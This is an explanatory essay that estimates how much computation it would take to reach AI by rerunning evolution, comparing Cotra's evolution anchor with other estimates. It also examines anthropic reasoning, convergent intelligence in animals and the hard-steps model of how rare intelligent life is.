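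The slip affects their conclusion about hardware. Japan's K computer, which they cite as the fastest of its day, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that pace, a century would make computers nearly 10¹⁵ times faster, just about reaching 10³¹. Shulman and Bostrom write that a century wouldn't be enough, and with the corrected figure they are clearly right. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10³⁷ about 140.

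### Cotra's evolution anchor

The most influential estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She compared that amount with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation one human brain does from birth to about age 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds). The highest is the evolution anchor, the total computation that nervous systems have done over evolutionary history.

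Cotra's calculation has three inputs:

- Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds (closer to 2 × 10¹⁶, but she rounds down).
- Our typical ancestor over that time was tiny, so she uses the nematode, a small worm. She assumes that each nematode performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, based on the roughly 7,500 connections between neurons in one species.
- About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time.

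Multiplying the last two gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which over 10¹⁶ seconds totals 10⁴¹ FLOP. Seven billion people would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms, but the human population was far smaller for almost all of our history. Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times the figure in Cotra's report.

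Both calculations include the number 10²⁵, but it counts neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's and FLOP per second in Cotra's. With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's animals perform 10²⁸ FLOP per second, a thousand times more than Cotra's. Two differences contribute about equally to this gap. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10²³ in total, some 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's animals. Imitating each of those neurons also takes about 33 FLOP per second in Cotra's calculation, 30 times less than in the simple model. Neither set of assumptions is obviously better, so the estimate of 10⁴¹ could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

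Cotra says she spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other. She may have set it too low, because she left out the cells that did work similar to that of neurons before true neurons existed, and because simulating a tiny animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few neurons. She gave a 10 percent probability that this anchor best describes how much computation transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, and another 10 percent that it would need even more.

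### The cost of a world to live in

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) objects that anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate the environment in which brains evolved, as well as the brains themselves. Similarly, a program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. For comparison, the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a supercomputer built only to forecast the weather runs at 6 × 10¹⁶.

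In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for suggestions like these. Over Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds, running Minecraft's hardware would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, running an older supercomputer's model of the atmosphere would add 4 × 10²⁹, and running the faster weather computer would add 6 × 10³². All three are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

But these totals assume that all animals share one world of that quality. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed surroundings as detailed as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's anchor. A simulation between these extremes could use as much computation for the world as for all the nervous systems in it. That would only double the total, and it would provide about 20 billion operations per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. This might be enough for a landscape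 with large animals, but it may be too little for soil, where a square metre can contain millions of worms. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life and made little progress.

At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose based the estimate in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* on the number of atoms. The blogger started with ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to account for everything else, and assumed one FLOP per atom per second. This gives 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second and 10⁶⁰ FLOP in total. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one operation per atom per second is far too few for real chemistry and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. There is also little reason to think that the evolution of intelligence depended on the position of every atom.

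### A limit from sunlight

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil tried to avoid guesses about worms and worlds by starting from energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information always releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The amount of energy the Earth receives therefore sets an upper limit on how much ordinary computation could have taken place on it.

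Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the year's sunlight would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure costs 100 times more.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
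- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the minimum.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.

Together these lower the figure to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10³⁶, which gives 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

The energy budget is the most reliable number in any of these estimates, but the last two reductions are guesses, so 10⁴⁵ is not a strict limit. It also applies only to the computation that natural processes did. Simulating a process, such as a cup of tea falling, can take much more energy than the process itself.

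Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by assuming that the Earth turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with the body's efficiency and 6 × 10⁴⁰ with the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's anchor. However, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their brain-based result is three million times lower, so their calculation must include other large reductions. It is better to treat their results as additional estimates than as upper limits.

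### How far AI developers are from these totals

AI developers rarely publish how much computation their largest training runs use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. According to Alexander, Epoch puts the growth in training computation since 2020 at about 3.6-fold a year. If that pace has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A tenfold error in this extrapolation would change the waiting times in the table by less than two years.

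| Estimate | Rate in nature's own time (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) | Years until one training run matches the total, at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from the energy use of bodies and brains | about 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 23–24 |
| Cotra, nervous systems only | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ | 24 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neuron model | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neuron model | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 31 |
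| Erdil, from sunlight | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10⁴⁵ | 31 |
| Cotra's worms, each with a Minecraft-quality world | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 38 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neuron model | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 43 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ | 58 |

The waiting times are short because they assume that computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, which multiplies it by about 360,000 in a decade. That growth is unlikely to last 24 years, because much of it comes from companies spending more each year, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for decades. At the slower pace that Shulman and Bostrom used, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, reaching even Cotra's total would take about 90 years.

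Energy is a more serious obstacle. A generous figure for current AI chips is 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁸ joules, or all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in 2,500 years. Even if engineers could build computers that worked at Landauer's limit at room temperature, with 100 erasures per FLOP, they would need about 3 × 10²² joules, or about fifty years of the world's present energy use. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody runs them at anywhere near this scale. So AI developers almost certainly won't rerun evolution in full within the next few decades, even on the lower estimates.

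The case for evolving AI therefore depends on how much computation a better-aimed search could save. Shulman and Bostrom guess that it might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a range too wide to settle the question. Starting from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, a saving of five orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, about 15 years away at the current growth rate. A saving of ten leaves 10³¹, about six years away. A saving of 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a single fast graphics card can perform in under a minute, but nobody knows which shortcuts would save that much.

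Cotra gives two reasons why AI research would probably need less computation than evolution used. The number of animals alive at once depends on food and space, so natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival also depends heavily on luck, and an artificial test could remove much of that noise. These are sound reasons to expect some reduction, but we can't work out from them how large it would be.

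Existing AI suggests that a completely different method can need far less computation than evolution did. Cotra's example was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which the worms in her estimate would perform in a hundredth of a second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did to reach the same ability, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the first animals with neurons. A leading model today has used about as much computation as the worms would perform in five minutes, and it can often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But such models have also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so we can't attribute the whole difference to gradient descent.

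### Why better algorithms don't make a rerun cheaper

Developers also find better ways to train their models. Epoch estimates that new methods make each unit of computation about three times as useful every year. Computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year, so effective computation, the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods to get the same result, grows about 10.7-fold a year.

The faster rate doesn't apply to evolution's total, so the estimated wait for 10⁴¹ stays at 24 years rather than falling to 13. A literal rerun of evolution takes a fixed amount of work, set by the number of worms, the operations for each worm and the number of seconds. A better network design or a cleaner set of training texts doesn't reduce that work. Only faster ways to simulate nerve cells and their surroundings would, and Epoch's figure doesn't measure those.

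Cotra's forecast lowers the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³⁶ by 2100. That is reasonable if the goal is to get the same result by any search that uses less computation. Even then, progress on language models is a poor guide to how fast the required computation will fall, because the rate of improvement varies greatly between tasks. According to Alexander, later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

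### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her six anchors with predictions about spending, hardware prices and algorithms, and got a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner. Alexander examined what went wrong with Cotra's forecast, relying on John Crox's 2025 comparison of its assumptions with Epoch's data.

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would become cheaper, but she ignored the possibility that companies might run their training for longer. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when they actually improved by about 200 percent. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition network took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed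 a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad task. But the old benchmark was easy and had little left to gain, and progress at the frontier was much faster.

Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (Epoch's growth rate for computation alone also happens to be 3.6-fold a year.) Over six years, the expected rate multiplies effective computation by about 2,200, and the actual rate multiplies it by 1.5 million. Crox put Epoch's rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

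Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled the result. That is fair as far as the growth rates go. But the anchors are supposed to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs, and those estimates haven't been tested in the same way because nobody has built it yet. When Alexander calls the original date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with other forecasts.

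The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. It had only a tenth of the weight, and Alexander says the date barely changes if one uses only the middle anchor, which is based on a network about the size of a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, rejects all estimates of this kind. In a 2021 essay on what he called "the trick that never works", he argued that different designs use computation in different ways, so we can't infer how much the first human-level AI will use from how much brains or evolution used. No amount of extra computation would have turned the simple chatbots of the 1960s into GPT-3, and he expected AI to keep advancing through new methods that nobody could foresee.

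In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel from the growth of ships. The scientist extends the trend in ship size to find the date when ships will be as large as the Moon, and predicts space travel for that date. Ships were growing steadily, but getting to the Moon took rockets.

Events since then have supported only part of this objection. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Alexander thinks that AI has progressed fairly smoothly as computation has increased, and that no change of method as large as Yudkowsky predicted has happened. The closest to such a change is the practice, since about 2024, of letting models reason at length before they answer. But Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI to come sooner than Cotra's median estimate,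 and most forecasters have moved towards that view.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Carl Shulman and others replied to Yudkowsky that new methods tend to follow soon after computers become powerful enough to use them. If so, computation can still be a good guide to the timing of progress, even though the methods are unpredictable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra on different grounds. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the anchors as upper bounds rather than predictions of exactly how much computation AI will need. If we are confident that one very expensive method would produce advanced AI, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody has probably built such AI, by that method or a cheaper one. An unforeseen method would only bring the date forward, so on this reading, Yudkowsky's point that future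 AI won't use computation as evolution did is no objection to the upper bound.

This is a good answer if the compute-heavy method would work. Yudkowsky's more damaging claim is that nobody knows whether it would. He applies this even to the method Cotra describes in most detail, training a network like today's on a much larger scale. The claim is even stronger for the evolution anchor.

### Whether the anchor is an upper bound

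Cotra thought it about 90 percent likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. She could see a case for 75 percent, but not for 50 or less. She argued that even experts who doubt machine learning have hardly considered what a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than any affordable one might do, so they have little reason to be confident that it would fail.

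Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the forecast in 2022, doubts that the anchor can serve as an upper bound. Someone with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still have to decide what to run. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin lists three things that a rerun of evolution needs besides neurons: a complex environment, simulated bodies that connect the brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs to search. Lin expects the first two to be demanding but possible.

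The third is harder, because nobody knows how to describe a space that contains something like a human brain and is also practical to search. If programmers make the space too small, it may leave out every design that works, and if they make it too large, the search may never find one. The designs that AI researchers explore are also simpler than brains. In a brain, signals run backwards as well as forwards through a complicated web of connections that changes over a lifetime, while in most artificial networks the designer fixes the layout before training starts.

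Baum's work suggests that evolution had already solved much of this problem before the first neuron appeared, by organising genomes so that small changes often produce a working body. Cotra's anchor starts with the first neurons, so it leaves out more than three billion years of that work. An engineer who used 10⁴¹ FLOP to search a badly chosen space of designs could fail to find one that works.

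The evolution anchor estimates only how much nervous systems computed during a search that also used genomes, bodies and a planet. It is therefore an upper bound only if engineers can replace those without much more computation. Even simulating Earth's whole history would be enough only if that history was not exceptionally lucky. Human-level AI may well need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, but the best evidence for that now comes from the abilities of existing models. Ahuja and Schmidt already thought in 2023 that such direct evidence had made Cotra's anchors less useful than when she published them.

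## Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth was a lucky accident

Even a perfect rerun of Earth's history could fail to produce intelligence if the original depended on extraordinary luck. We can't tell from our own existence whether it did. Human-level intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with life, or on one in a trillion. Either way, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only be gathered where there are observers.

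If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, that would undermine both versions of the hopeful argument, since both assume that it was not hard to evolve. Earth's history would also understate how much search is needed to produce it. Suppose one in a million planets with simple nervous systems produces human-level intelligence. An engineer who reran the process would need about a million attempts on average, and the evolution anchor would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far worse case, Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life evolves intelligence.

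### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence against Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

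Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to (all the people in the rooms, for example). Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent of people are. Your room number is therefore 100 times more likely after heads, and the probability of heads rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 99 percent.

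Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should be 99 percent sure of tails. Seeing the number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which exactly cancels the earlier shift.

| | Probability of heads before you see the room number | Probability of heads after you see it |
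|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1% | 50% |

The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the reference class is all beings whose intelligence evolved, our existence doesn't change the odds between easy evolution and Hard Intelligence. Every such being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers as under Hard Intelligence. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be favoured by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

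The Self-Indication Assumption favours worlds with many observers who see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence took billions of years to evolve and a sky with no sign of anyone else. Few observers would see this if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere and then spread, so the assumption doesn't favour worlds where intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Shulman and Bostrom think it favours worlds where intelligence evolves fairly often but usually takes billions of years, and where something else, such as the difficulty of travel between stars, keeps civilisations apart.

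Many people object to the Self-Indication Assumption because it would teach us so much about biology without our looking at any. It would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we initially gave that idea any chance. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that somebody could invent a theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes", and a believer in the assumption would struggle to reject it.

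The assumption does have the advantage of making the choice of reference class irrelevant. A larger class makes a hypothesis more likely because it contains more observers, but less likely by the same factor because we are a smaller part of it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the choice can change the answer. In the coin toss, for example, you learn nothing from your room number about how the coin landed if your reference class includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms.

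Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to avoid both problems. They split the evidence into two parts, that somebody with exactly your memories exists and that you are that person out of all the observers. If there are N observers and each has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the first part has probability Nε and the second 1/N. The product is ε, so the number of observers cancels out. They also argue that the reference class makes no difference if it is large enough for the question, though so far they have shown this only with examples. N cancels only if the universe is big enough to contain somebody on either hypothesis. The part we can see has something like 10²⁴ stars, so Hard Intelligence needs a universe vastly larger than that, which cosmologists can't rule out.

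Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, denies that the selection effect applies to the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), the reasoning is that Earth was like other lifeless Earth-like planets before life began, so we can treat it as a fair sample of them, although a single case can't tell us much. This seems mistaken, because Earth was singled out for study only after life appeared on it. A winning lottery ticket is also like the others before the draw, but choosing it afterwards because it won doesn't give a fair sample of tickets.

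Unless we accept the Self-Indication Assumption, then, we have to look for evidence that we wouldn't have been bound to find.

### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

Our ancestors had to evolve every trait that human intelligence requires, however improbable. But observers could have found themselves on a planet where no other lineage evolved those traits. Suppose echolocation appears on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and we think the two equally likely. Finding echolocating bats on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, can provide the same kind of evidence about intelligence.

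Octopuses are the most distant example, as the last ancestor they share with us was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our lineage separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, with no training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

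However, if crows and apes inherited the brain circuits behind their intelligence from a common ancestor, they would show that intelligence evolved only once. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over whether they did. Birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain that handles reasoning and, in humans, language. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain has circuits similar to those in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had both inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two regions grow from different places, which suggested separate origins.

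In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies on this question. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chickens, mice and geckos. All three have sensory circuits in which some neurons receive signals from deeper in the brain, others combine them and others send the result onwards. To see when these neurons form, the researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks new cells. In the region Karten had studied, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons of the neocortex form before them. Structures inherited from a common ancestor usually develop in the same way, so the researchers concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and come to work alike.

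The other two studies found more shared inheritance. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) report that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with reptiles and mammals, though many of the excitatory types have diverged. Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved their circuits separately, using some cell types and DNA inherited from a common ancestor. But these are sensory circuits, which geckos also have, so the findings are stronger evidence about perception than about how crows reason.

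Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like a crow's or an elephant's from the first nervous systems was probably not extremely hard. But all these animals descend from an ancestor that already had neurons, and evolving that ancestor may have taken enormous luck. The luck could also lie in some detail that nobody has noticed. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The animals also share a planet, so an unusually favourable climate or a well-timed asteroid could have helped all of them.

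Octopuses and crows may also think in ways that evolution could never have extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to anything else.

Finally, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The last stretch may be very hard to evolve, or humans may have kept other species from completing it. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken the niche of dominant tool-user, perhaps at the expense of the Neanderthals. If the first species to reach human level usually stops others from following, most observers will find themselves alone even where the last stretch is easy. We can therefore learn little from convergence about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve from that of apes.

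### Hard steps and the time left

The dates of evolutionary events are also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the Sun's whole lifetime, to within a factor of about two. This is odd, because the first depends on biology and the second on how fast a star burns its fuel. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the two typically took about the same time. Carter therefore thought it most likely that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. In that case it never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it usually appears fairly late in the star's life.

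Carter attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that the expected wait for each is longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the idea with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Somebody has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear about an attempt only if all five locks open within the hour. In one such attempt, the times were roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks opened much faster than the others, but the three hard ones took about the same time, although their expected times range from 1 to 100 hours. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

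To see why, suppose n hard steps have to happen in order within a window of length T, and step i has a small constant chance λᵢ per year of happening once the step before it is complete. Because the window is so short compared with the expected waits, the relative likelihood of any particular set of dates is almost exactly λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. Among the planets that complete every step in time, every ordered set of dates is therefore equally likely, as if the dates were n darts thrown at random along a timeline. The darts divide the timeline into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last dart, each with an average length of T/(n + 1). Making a step harder reduces the number of planets that succeed but doesn't change the average dates on those planets.

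The probability of finishing in time is λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!, so it grows as the n-th power of the time available. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 32 times the chance. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to model when civilisations should appear across the universe.

We can estimate the number of hard steps from how much longer Earth will stay habitable. As the Sun brightens, it will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. If n hard steps fall at random within a window of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 5.5/(n + 1) billion years. Setting this equal to the one billion years left gives n = 4.5, or four or five hard steps. This is only the best fit, and other numbers are plausible because the gaps between random steps vary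 a great deal.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of a billion years or more being left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 2 in a billion |

The date when intelligence evolved on Earth is reasonably consistent with either one hard step or ten. Carter first estimated one or two, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about five billion more years. After climate scientists shortened that forecast, he raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The model does rule out hundreds of hard steps, and therefore the idea that luck sped up evolution at every stage.

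The model also limits how many hard steps can be recent. If there were five and the last was human intelligence, the other four would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the six million years since our split from the chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that there was probably at most one hard step in that period. The chance that at least one of the four fell in the 600 million years since the first nervous systems is higher, at 44 percent.

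However, the dates can't reveal every kind of luck. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear usually can't develop into a human-like brain and keeps better designs from getting started. Most planets would then never produce such a brain. On the few that happened to start with a good design, evolution would run at an ordinary pace, so the dates wouldn't show how lucky those planets had been.

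### How rare the dates make intelligence

We can't tell how hard each step was from the number of steps, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate it from the dates when the steps happened. In one version of their model, intelligence requires three transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (complex cells like those of animals and plants) and the evolution of human intelligence. They assumed almost no prior knowledge of how long each should take, so the expected wait could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet where all three transitions had happened in time.

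| Chance of intelligence evolving within Earth's habitable lifetime | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Less than 1 in 10¹² | 49% | 94% |
| Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | 16% | 70% |

These numbers are weaker evidence that intelligence is rare than they look, because they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates are evidence against very short waits, since a transition that took a billion years probably wasn't one that usually takes a million. But they can't help us tell a typical wait of a trillion years from one of a billion billion, because both would look the same on a planet where intelligence evolved. The probabilities for extreme rarity therefore depend on the longest expected wait assumed possible. If that limit were about six billion years for each transition, there would be a 50 percent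 probability that intelligence had more than a 10 percent chance of evolving on Earth.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonable, because nobody understands these transitions well enough to rule out very long waits. For instance, they note that human language may depend on a rare combination of mutations that were useless separately, although other researchers think language evolved by gradual selection. The Snyder-Beattie calculation makes a convincing case that the dates are compatible with extreme rarity. It is less convincing as evidence that intelligence is that rare, because someone who knew the biology better could reasonably start from a narrower range.

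Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would change the result much more than evidence that it happened earlier. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely. But finding three-billion-year-old eukaryotes wouldn't rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption would reach the opposite conclusion from the same model, because that assumption gives almost no weight to worlds where intelligence hardly ever evolves.

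### The case against hard steps

Physicists, economists and futurists did most of the work on hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examine the model from the point of view of Earth history in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that these fit the model quite well, since each seems to have happened only once and the gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. But they argue that there may have been no hard steps.

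A transition can look unique because the other examples died out. An ancestor of plants and algae took in a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and biologists thought this had happened only once until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

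The first success can also prevent a second. Microbes that released oxygen may have outcompeted others that were beginning to evolve the same ability. The oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began, so life could hardly start again in the same way today. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder" and suggest that humans may have done the same to other intelligent primates.

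They attribute our late appearance to the environment. People can't live permanently with less than about 55 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Earth has therefore been suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history. Eukaryotes also needed some oxygen, which was scarce until more than two billion years ago. On this account, evolution produced each innovation fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and most of the delay was geological.

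Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely, since otherwise the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. It also leaves much of Carter's coincidence unexplained, because oxygen might have taken a tenth as long to build up, or ten times as long. They suggest that Earth may have been slow, but if so, and if intelligence is common, most observers should live on faster planets and have more time left than we do.

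Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that vertebrates couldn't move onto land until oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until they did. This made fast transitions more likely, but more than 60 percent of the probability remained on worlds where intelligence has less than a one in 10¹² chance of evolving. The test used the same very broad range of waiting times as their main result, so it has the same weakness. The dispute will probably remain open until somebody finds life elsewhere or works out in detail how these transitions happened.

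### Which luck would matter to an engineer

Only some of the ways Earth may have been lucky matter to AI developers. A well-placed planet, a stable climate and a breathable atmosphere may all be rare, but a computer needs none of them. If Mills and colleagues are right, a lack of oxygen held evolution back for much of its four billion years, a delay that engineers can also avoid.

The origin of life and of complex cells may have been the luckiest events in our history, but they matter little to somebody who already has working computers. Even an engineer who wanted to evolve a mind could start later. Hannun suggests starting with a digital version of simple multicellular organisms, which people understand fairly well and which appeared after most of evolution's time had passed. Only the last one or two of the five candidate hard steps would then remain. The engineer would still need a good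 substitute for those organisms' genomes, so any luck that made genomes easy to search would matter.

If neurons evolved by luck, that could matter more, since a brain depends on them. Shulman and Bostrom note that models of single neurons predict their behaviour well but might still miss something important. But artificial networks made of far simpler units can now recognise objects and write fluently, so those abilities at least don't depend on any hidden property of living cells.

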